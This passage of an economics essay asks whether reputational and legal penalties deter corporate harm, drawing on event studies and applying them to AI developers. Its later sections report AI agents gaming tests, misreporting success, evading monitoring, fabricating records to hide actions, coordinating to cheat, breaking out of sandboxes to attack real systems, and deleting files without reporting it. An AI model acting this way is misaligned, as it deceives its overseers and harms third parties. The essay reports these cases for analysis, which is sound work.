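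These firms lost 38% of their value on average. Karpoff, Lee and Martin attribute two-thirds of that loss to reputation, 8.8% to expected legal penalties, and the rest, about a quarter, to the correction of inflated prices. Lost reputation therefore cost the average firm about 25% of its value. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per firm.

Customers sometimes leave a firm after misconduct. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, found that criminal allegations against public companies often came with reports that customers had ended or suspended their dealings. The energy company Enron is an extreme case. Some of its businesses were still profitable after it corrected its accounts, but they failed too because buyers and sellers of electricity no longer trusted it to keep its side of a deal.

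Karpoff argued during the Enron scandal that reputation would prevent fraud better than tighter regulation. The evidence gives that view some support where the victims are people the firm needs to trade with. Karpoff reached a different conclusion in later work on pollution.

### Pollution

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. They concluded that it is mainly the law that disciplines polluters. According to a summary of the same title by the investment manager Mirova, the sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation.

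In the cases with data on penalties, the fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while its shares fell by only 0.62%. Investors may already have expected some of those costs. When the researchers left out cases that first became public when they were settled, about a fifth of the loss in value remained unexplained, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

The size of the loss depended on the eventual fine or damages award, not on the type of harm or the cost of cleaning it up. A polluter that did twice as much damage but paid the same fine could expect to lose about the same amount.

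Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the same result, and again found no clear reputational penalty in newer data. Average legal penalties had risen but had shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them. If the law is the main deterrent, that deterrent had weakened for a typical polluter.

### A cleaner test from Britain

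Losses in American cases are hard to measure because the news often comes out over several years, as reports of an investigation are followed by charges, a settlement and private lawsuits. Armour and colleagues used British cases, in which regulators used to make a single announcement at the end that gave the amount of any fine and usually of any compensation. Shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown in Britain.

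The study began with 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. It then excluded cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear, the company had changed hands or other news could have moved the share price. That left 40 cases. In 26, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example by failing to guard against money laundering.

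| Average, as a share of company value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price, adjusted for the market | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational penalty | 2.31% | None |

Companies that had harmed third parties paid larger fines, yet their shares rose slightly, though too little to distinguish from zero. Armour and colleagues point out that the rise could also reflect investors' relief that the company had not cheated its customers.

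With only fourteen cases, the results can't rule out an average fall of about 2% after harm to third parties, although the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. The pattern also held when the researchers put back most of the cases they had removed. Karpoff and Lott had found the same pattern in American data, which makes a fluke less likely.

This is probably because third parties don't do business with the firm, so they have none to withdraw. When a bank lets criminals launder money, the criminals' victims may bank somewhere else, and the bank's own depositors receive the same service as before. Customers can even gain from harm to others, since a factory that saves money by polluting a river can sell its steel at a lower price.

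In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should penalize harm to third parties much more heavily than harm to customers and investors. In their sample, the average fine for harming third parties was less than a tenth of the reputational penalty for harming customers or investors.

### Cyberattacks

Customers may blame a company for poor security after a cyberattack, even though the company is partly a victim. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024), Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues studied 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Share prices fell by about 0.8% on average, close to what earlier studies found.

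The average loss of 0.8% was no longer statistically significant when Celeny and colleagues corrected for two problems with the usual statistical tests. Those tests treat each incident as separate evidence, but many of the companies in the sample were technology firms whose shares tend to move together. The tests also assume that shares are no more volatile than usual when the news breaks, but news of an attack can make prices swing more widely. The estimate itself did not change, but there is much less certainty that the true effect differs from zero.

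Data breaches were the only type of incident with a statistically significant effect of their own, a fall of about 1.2–1.3%. That would fit the broader pattern, since breaches often expose customers' records. But the researchers tested ten types of incident, so one could have appeared significant by chance.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, reported less reassuring results for companies. Across 776 attacks on American companies over the same years, the average loss was $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a larger sample can detect a smaller effect and a few very large companies can dominate an average in dollars.

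Smaller companies seem to lose a much larger share of their value. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, examined 54 reports that companies had filed with the American securities regulator about serious incidents. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% over about a week, while shares in larger ones rose 0.43%. Block did not adjust for market movements, so the exact figures are unreliable, but Armour and colleagues also found smaller proportional losses at larger firms. They suggest that investors already know more about large companies, and so learn less from a single announcement.

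### Environmental and social misconduct in recent studies

Two studies from 2026 suggest that most incidents that harm outsiders still cost companies very little, even though investors now hear much more about companies' environmental and social records than they did in the 1990s.

*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) analysed 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance failures at 2,309 American companies between 2007 and 2020. The average loss was 0.08% of market value over three days and 0.12% over seven, or $60–90 million for a company of average size in the sample. Purely environmental news had a significant effect only when the incident was relatively severe, and even then the loss was at most 0.2%.

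Across all kinds of incidents, the more severe ones cost companies 0.13% over three days and the milder ones 0.05%. Over seven days the gap disappeared, with losses of 0.11% for the more severe incidents and 0.13% for the milder ones. These results are weak evidence about disasters, because the severity scale has only three levels and most of the incidents were small. But they suggest that, for ordinary incidents, the penalty grows slowly with the harm.

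Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2026), in *Market Perceptions of ESG Reputational Risk in the US Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied 3,720 events at 116 companies. Environmental incidents reduced share prices, while social and governance failures had no significant effect. That is nearly the reverse of Muktadir-Al-Mukit's result, perhaps because drug companies are unusual. Severity made no clear difference here either, and larger firms again lost less. They also cite a review of earlier environmental event studies, in which the average fall was about 2% but the median was about 0.6%, so a few events with very large falls seem to account for much of the average.

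Neither study subtracts the fines and damages that investors expected, so the purely reputational losses could be even smaller.

### Four disasters

The four companies below caused far more harm than those in a typical event study. Only Union Carbide's figure comes from an event study. The others are simple falls in market value from before the disaster to a low point afterwards, so they include the effects of whatever else was happening in the market.

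| Company | Value before | Fall in value | Settlement or official cost | Who bore other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide | $3.4 billion | 31.5% | $470 million | Victims and the Indian public |
| BP | $189 billion | 55% | $61.6 billion | Taxpayers, through tax relief |
| TEPCO | ¥3.4 trillion | Over 90% | ¥23.4 trillion | Electricity customers, other power companies and taxpayers |
| PG&E | $25 billion | Over 85% | $25.5 billion | Fire victims and insurers |

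**Union Carbide.** In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The American chemical company Union Carbide owned just over half of the subsidiary that ran the plant. Muktadir-Al-Mukit puts the toll at more than 3,000 immediate deaths and 20,000 later ones, though estimates vary widely and official counts are lower. At $1 million a life, the low figure used earlier, 20,000 deaths amount to $20 billion in harm, compared with Union Carbide's value of about $11 billion in today's money.

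An American judge sent the victims' claims to India, where the government settled them in 1989 for $470 million. Families of those who died received about $2,200 on average. India later asked for more than $1 billion extra, but its Supreme Court rejected the request in 2023.

Union Carbide's shares lost about $1.1 billion in value, more than twice the settlement. Investors had feared a much larger award, so the difference should not be counted as a reputational penalty. Within about a year, a rival was offering more for the company than it had been worth before the leak. Union Carbide sold many of its best-known brands to fight off the takeover, and Dow Chemical bought what remained in 2001. Union Carbide could have paid considerably more, and the victims received too little mainly because the law required so little of the company.

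The explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP's market value fell by about $105 billion in just over two months. By 2016 the company put the total cost of the disaster at $61.6 billion, or $44 billion after tax relief. BP sold assets and suspended its dividend, but it stayed in business and paid what it owed.

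More than half of the fall in BP's shares had reversed by early 2011, so uncertainty about the size of the bill had probably caused much of the panic. Customers reacted only mildly. Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings, in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (2020), found that sales at BP petrol stations fell by 4.2% in the month after the spill, and that profit margins fell by 2.9 cents a gallon.

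BP's payments were probably not far below the harm, and may have exceeded it. Richard Bishop and colleagues estimated in *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (2017) that Americans would have paid $17.2 billion to prevent the damage to nature, excluding losses to fishing and tourism. BP was worth far more than the harm it did and still had the accident. A high enough V gives a company a reason to be careful, but its managers can still misjudge the risk.

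The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down in March 2011. By 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant at ¥23.4 trillion, about seven times what TEPCO was worth before the disaster. Japanese law made the operator liable without limit, but TEPCO could not pay that much.

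The government created a fund to lend TEPCO the money for compensation. TEPCO and other nuclear power companies repay that money partly out of their customers' bills. In 2012 the government also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in return for majority control. Existing shareholders lost most of their money but kept their shares, whereas an ordinary bankruptcy would probably have left them with nothing.

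TEPCO's staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, well above its defences. The company asked for more research instead of building higher defences. The theory would predict this decision from a firm whose owners' losses could reach only about a seventh of the harm, but doubt about the forecast may explain it just as well.

**Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E)** supplies power to much of northern and central California. In November 2018 its equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later, facing potential claims of more than $30 billion from that fire and others.

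PG&E settled for $25.5 billion. Insurers accepted $11 billion for claims of about $20 billion. Victims were promised $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, and the trust that pays them has covered roughly 70% of each approved claim. The old shareholders kept a reduced stake even though the victims did not receive full payment, so a bankrupt company's owners do not always lose everything.

TEPCO and PG&E were judgment-proof in the ordinary sense that they could not pay all the damages they owed, and TEPCO fell short by much more. Neither had much reason to fear losing customers, because most households in the Tokyo area could not choose another electricity supplier until 2016, and most of PG&E's customers have no other company to deliver their power. Their shareholders lost money because of the damages, which would have wiped out the same shareholder value that a loss of trust reduces.

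### Boeing and customers who could leave

The failure of the 737 MAX directly hurt Boeing's customers, the airlines. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. Airlines had to cancel flights, and their passengers had reason to fear the plane.

Boeing's shares fell after the first crash but reached a record high on March 1, 2019, nine days before the second. Investors apparently blamed the first crash on bad luck or the airline. If Boeing's shares had kept pace with the American market from then until the end of the year, the company would have been worth about $280 billion instead of about $183 billion. Boeing put the direct cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, which leaves roughly $78 billion of the shortfall unexplained, about a third of the company's value before the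 second crash.

The $78 billion is a crude estimate, because nine months of other news also affected the share price. Some of the loss also came from a government ban on flying the plane rather than from customers' distrust. At the official US value of a life, the 346 deaths come to $4.7 billion. Boeing's estimated loss was still many times this direct harm, as the pattern of customer harm would predict.

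Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders for Boeing's 737 MAX, but many had no ready alternative because Airbus, the only other large maker of such aircraft, had a waiting list of several years. Some airlines, including Ryanair in December 2020, ordered more MAX jets. The penalty did not fix Boeing's quality problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to refit its bolts.

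### How much of this applies to AI developers

Most business customers can replace an AI model much more easily than an airline can replace its fleet. A developer whose assistant leaks users' files could lose many of those users within weeks. The studies of fraud and the Boeing case suggest that reputation could be a strong incentive to prevent such failures. A 25% loss, like the one Karpoff, Lee and Martin found, would cost Anthropic about $440 billion at its November 2026 value.

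A pandemic or an attack on a power grid would be closer to pollution. Most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, and a company that uses the model to write software would still get good software from it. Some customers would leave anyway, as some of BP's did, but the studies give little reason to expect the developer to lose a large share of V as a result.

In the four disasters, the companies lost between a third and nearly all of their value, mostly because of what investors expected them to pay. BP, TEPCO and PG&E faced laws that made it fairly easy to hold them responsible. In the United States, it is much less clear when an AI developer must pay for harm that someone else does with its model. If the courts are slow or the evidence is poor, the developer's losses could be closer to Union Carbide's.

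These cases are also famous because the losses were so large, so they probably overstate what a typical disaster costs a company. None of them involved harm on the scale of COVID-19. Fukushima comes closest to the situation this argument is about, with costs several times the value of the firm. The public paid most of the excess.

Governments could punish an AI developer more quickly than customers or courts would. They grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and Japan eventually shut down all its nuclear reactors after Fukushima, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. A similar reaction to an AI catastrophe could destroy the responsible developer's business even if no customer left.

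An accident at one AI developer could also destroy its rivals' businesses, which slightly weakens each developer's reason to be careful. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone else's accident will close the whole industry first, its own care protects only 80% of its future profits. The developers would therefore share an interest in making one another safer. American power companies had the same interest after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, so they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

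## Whether small AI failures can stand in for large ones

AI models fail in small ways all the time, and customers may be able to tell from these failures which developers are careless before a catastrophe happens. For example, a coding agent deletes a test it couldn't pass and reports success, or an assistant shows one customer's files to another. If the carelessness behind these failures also makes catastrophes more likely, customers who leave over the small failures give the developer a reason to prevent the large ones too, even if those customers have never thought about catastrophes.

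The idea that small failures can stand in for large ones is probably the best reply to the case against relying on reputation. Small failures are common, so a record of them builds up quickly. Each one also costs a developer much less than V, the most a firm can lose, so that limit doesn't weaken the penalty.

### How small penalties could add up

In the worked example, a $2 trillion developer that could cause a $20 trillion catastrophe spends $7.8 billion on care when $12.4 billion would be efficient. Suppose that with no care its model would also cause 1,000 visible failures over its life, each doing little harm, and that care reduces them at the same rate as it reduces the risk of catastrophe. If each visible failure costs the developer ℓ billion dollars in lost business, the developer minimises

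x + (1,000ℓ + 100)·e^(−0.5x)

Society still wants to minimise x + 1,000·e^(−0.5x). The two sums are the same when ℓ is 0.9, so a penalty of $900 million per failure would make the developer take efficient care. The developer would then have only two visible failures, which would cost it $1.8 billion in total.

A penalty of that size is plausible. It is 0.045% of the developer's value, and Muktadir-Al-Mukit found an average loss of 0.08% after news of environmental, social and governance failures. In general, the penalty per failure has to be

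a(h − V)/N

where a is the chance of catastrophe with no care and N is the number of visible failures with no care. The more common the small failures are, the less customers need to punish each one.

All of this holds only if preventing visible failures also reduces the chance of catastrophe. Let s be the overlap, so that a dollar spent preventing visible failures reduces the chance of catastrophe as much as s dollars spent preventing catastrophe directly. In the table, the penalty is still $900 million, and the developer can spend money on either problem.

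| Overlap (s) | Spending on visible failures | Direct spending on catastrophe | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.2 billion | $7.8 billion | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | $13.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | $12.8 billion | Nothing | 0.03% |
| 1 | $12.4 billion | Nothing | 0.01% |

An overlap of 0.5 doesn't reduce the risk. The work on visible failures does as much to prevent catastrophe as $6.8 billion of direct spending would, so the developer cuts its direct spending by that amount. The risk falls only when the overlap exceeds about 0.56.

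Small penalties help more when the direct penalty for a catastrophe is weak, because the developer then has little direct spending to cut. The earlier allowances for tracing, delay and loyal customers reduced this developer's effective penalty to $280 billion and left a 0.71% chance of catastrophe. With an overlap of one-half, penalties for visible failures would cut that chance to about 0.22%.

A correlation between small and large failures would not meet the condition, which is about causes. Developers run by careful people might have fewer of both, and customers could then use small failures to pick a safer developer. But if a careless developer fixed only what customers complained about, its record would improve while its risk of large failures stayed the same.

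### When effort moves to what customers see

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In the simplest case, the worker finds all the tasks equally tiring and so spends every hour on the one that pays most. Paying more for a measured task therefore draws effort away from an unmeasured one. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

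With AI, customers are in the employer's position. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of safety engineers, since good ones are hard to hire quickly. An engineer who works on catastrophe prevention for a year cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. That reduction is worth $2 million to a developer with $2 trillion to lose, and $20 million to everyone if the harm would be $20 trillion. If fixing visible failures instead would save only $1 million in lost business, the developer assigns the engineer to catastrophe prevention.

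If customers become ten times less forgiving of visible failures, fixing those failures becomes worth $10 million per engineer. The developer then moves engineers away from catastrophe prevention, so the stronger reputational penalty raises the risk of catastrophe. In practice, the developer would probably move only some of the engineers, because it would fix the most damaging visible failures first and the rest would matter less.

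Holmström and Milgrom found that when a worker has one task that can be measured and another important one that can't, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage that rewards neither. This works if the worker will put some effort into both anyway. A similar approach isn't much use for AI, because millions of customers can't agree to stop penalizing developers for failures that annoy them. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. A developer could set up a separate team for catastrophic risk, though the developer would still choose the team's budget.

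In 2005, for example, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling personal injury rate for a sign that its American refineries were managing the risk of fires and explosions well. Measures that prevent slips and falls do little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel.

### AI failures with and without a common cause

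Cheating is the small AI failure most likely to share a cause with large ones. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model passes an automated check without doing the task properly. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing such checks, which can teach them to cheat. A coding agent that deletes a failing test is a nuisance, while an agent that breaks into another company's computers to find out how a test works has done something much more serious, but perhaps for the same reason.

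Experiments suggest that cheating spreads from one task to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six of the most capable models. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August showing that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. A developer that trained its models not to cheat could therefore reduce both kinds of failure.

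For factual mistakes, by contrast, the overlap is negative, because fixing the visible failure adds to the tail risk. Customers dislike a model that gets its chemistry or biology wrong, so a developer has a strong reason to make it more accurate. But a more accurate model could also be more helpful to someone trying to make a pathogen. The developer would have to prevent that separately, for example by training the model to refuse such requests, and most customers would never notice whether it had.

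A remedy for cheating can move the problem somewhere less visible. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and told them not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%. But some of the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers on the web to probing the computers that ran the test, and four models cheated more when given the instructions. Looking up an answer is fairly harmless, but probing those computers is closer to what a model would do if it were trying to escape.

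Small failures are common enough for customers to learn from. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions, and severe attempts to evade monitoring were about equally common. If a company's agents behaved like those in the study, it could expect about 20 severe cases of each in a month of 1,000 sessions. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its own capability evaluations.

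### How people interpret near misses

Customers also have to interpret a failure correctly. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people do this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants, including business students and NASA staff, judged a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Short of time, the manager had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw.

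Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third group read that the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss.

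In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone knew the odds of damage. They seem to have felt safer without learning anything new about the risk.

In a study of hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that near misses made people less cautious when the description stressed that nothing had happened, but more cautious when it stressed how close the damage had come. So the way a company describes an incident can affect how much its reputation suffers. A developer has an interest in saying that its safeguards limited the damage, even when it may have been luck.

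### The break-ins of 2026

Two groups of incidents in 2026 tested whether small failures had given warning of larger ones. The more serious was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking exercises in isolated computer environments (sandboxes). It later let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found.

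After failing to find a legitimate solution to its exercise, one agent set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents used it to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents created to test whether they could disguise their actions.

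The attack is good evidence that ordinary cheating and serious misbehaviour can have the same cause. It also had precursors. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. But these failures happened inside the company, where customers could not see them and so could not punish them.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic reported in September that, in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a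 security company's database.

Anthropic blamed two faults in the models, which had explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before. In a business exercise, for instance, a model had called price fixing unethical and then found excuses for doing it. The earlier failures therefore indicated what kind of problem to expect, but not how severe it would be. Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of anything this severe.

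A near miss can easily look like a success. In one of the four cases, an internal Anthropic model identified its target as real and stopped attacking. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it kept attacking most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, but changed its view after studying them longer.

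Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they did. The models were running without the safeguards in its released products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. That gives ordinary customers a good reason to stay, but it is much less reassuring to third parties, because a developer's internal tests can harm people who never use its products.

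### What the incidents cost the developers

Investors do not seem to have minded recent AI failures much. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its November share offer above the $70–78 it had expected and increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million. The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while the main American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows. OpenAI also raised money that month, less than four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

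Both companies were growing fast enough to hide a penalty, so strong demand does not prove there was none. Stan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Those figures cover the period before the company disclosed any of the incidents, so they show how fast it was growing but not how customers reacted. If revenue was on course to reach $30 billion in the second half and worried customers reduced it by a tenth, Anthropic would still report $27 billion, two-thirds more than in the first half, and outsiders would not notice the missing $3 billion.

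To estimate the penalty, a researcher would also want to compare the developer with a similar one that had no incidents, and there may not be one. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour by AI agents, across all the major AI companies. A customer who left OpenAI over the attack would have had to switch to another developer with problems of its own. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July, so an event study of the announcements isn't possible either.

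A break-in may even have served as advertising, since only a very capable model can carry one out. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, analysts asked whether Anthropic's disclosure reflected real worry or was marketing. One joked that AI companies now felt cool enough only if their models broke into other people's systems.

In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found that the shares of five American companies lost an average of 21% soon after an AI incident, after adjusting for the market. That is about 26 times the average loss that Celeny and colleagues found after cyberattacks. This suggests that AI incidents can be very expensive, but with only five companies, one extreme case could account for most of the average loss. If one company had lost 90% and the other four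 3.8% each, the average would be the same.

Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without. The incidents may have caused this, but companies already in trouble may have been more careless with AI, or their shares may have fallen for other reasons. These companies used AI to provide financial services, so their losses are weak evidence of what would happen to a company that develops the models.

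The clearest consequences for OpenAI have been legal. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

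California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet. If California wins, the cost to OpenAI could be much larger than the harm to Hugging Face. Proposals for punitive damages after near misses also aim to make the penalty much larger than the harm.

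According to Boone, at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to its own users. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to kill themselves. Preventing these terrible harms may require quite different work from keeping agents inside a sandbox. If the lawsuits lead OpenAI to move its best safety staff to chatbot conversations, Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests its tail risk could rise.

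OpenAI also slowed down voluntarily. Axios reported that it announced a two-week pause of some training in August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its most capable models now train with no live internet connection. Such pauses delay a company while its rivals keep working, so OpenAI evidently had some reason to take the problem seriously. Fear of losing customers may have been one reason, but so may fear of regulators, pressure from staff and concern about the danger itself.

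### A small accident that closed a company

A penalty can be far larger than the harm, as it was for Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

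Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying the cars were not safe enough and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise's staff had not told officials about the dragging when they met with them the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video but had internet trouble, and then failed to point out what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators.

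Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the United States. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

The fines came to only about $2 million. Nobody died in the accident, but if it reduced Cruise's value by even $5 billion, the loss was more than 300 times the $13.7 million that the US government counts for a death. This is strong evidence that companies can't ignore small failures. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and continued to expand, so the penalty fell on the company responsible rather than on the whole industry.

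The crash was only one reason Cruise closed. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars a year, and General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding when it shut the company down. Much of the damage to Cruise also came from how it dealt with regulators. Other companies could therefore learn to report accidents fully, which is useful, without getting better at preventing them.

Cruise was also easier to punish than an AI developer would be. It needed a permit to operate, so California could stop its cars within weeks, whereas the state had to sue OpenAI and wait for a court because the company needed no permit to test its agents. The link between small and large failures is also clearer for cars. A car that drags one injured pedestrian has failed at the same task as a car that kills one, and the worst accident a single taxi can cause is limited. A chatbot's everyday mistakes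 are a much less direct guide to whether it could help cause a pandemic.

### Comparing developers by their misconduct

Customers who want to punish carelessness need to know whose models misbehave most, and public complaints are a poor guide. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents and rates 3.4% of them as severe. But nobody has verified the reports, and a popular model will attract more of them than an obscure one that behaves worse.

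Giving every model the same tasks allows a better comparison. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat across 25 ordinary work scenarios. In an example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

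OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's two best models each cheated in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are considerably uncertain (the likely range for one of the Anthropic models is 1.2% to 7.8%), but not enough to explain the gaps between the top and bottom of the list. A customer could use these scores to choose a developer, and a developer with a bad score has a reason to improve it.

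It is harder to tell whether a low score means a low tail risk. Cawley (2026) quotes the claim in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and the experiments on cheating give it some support. The tracker also measures how often people can talk a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which is closer to a catastrophic risk. Results for three of the newest models are below, and lower is better in every column.

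| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The order is the same in all three columns, as we would expect if one underlying level of care affected everything. But two of the three models come from the same company, so this mostly compares OpenAI with Google. The pattern does not hold on another test, which suggests that care against one danger does not guarantee care against the rest. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

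OpenAI's position at the top of the list also counts somewhat against the idea that cheating scores predict serious incidents, since its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The company may have fixed much of the problem between July and November. But the attack came mainly from an internal model, and the released GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. Gray Swan's scores cover models that customers can use, not those a developer runs only internally.

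Gray Swan keeps its questions private so they stay out of models' training data. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks. A good check on the scores would be whether developers that do badly now later have more serious incidents than those that do well. The tracker is only days old, so nobody can make that comparison yet.

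## Ways to make developers pay for risk before the harm

Where customers and investors punish carelessness too weakly, governments can add penalties. They could try to fix four weaknesses of reputational penalties: a developer can't lose more than its value V, it may lose nothing for years, customers can't see a small chance of disaster, and many of the people at risk aren't customers. Most proposals address only some of these.

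### Safety rules

Steven Shavell compared rules with lawsuits in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Rules work better when a firm couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims might never sue because the harm appears late or is hard to trace. Lawsuits work better when firms know much more than regulators about the risks. Lawsuits also cost less to run, because courts deal only with accidents that happen. Catastrophic AI risk is a hard case because developers couldn't pay for the worst harms but know far more about their models than any government does.

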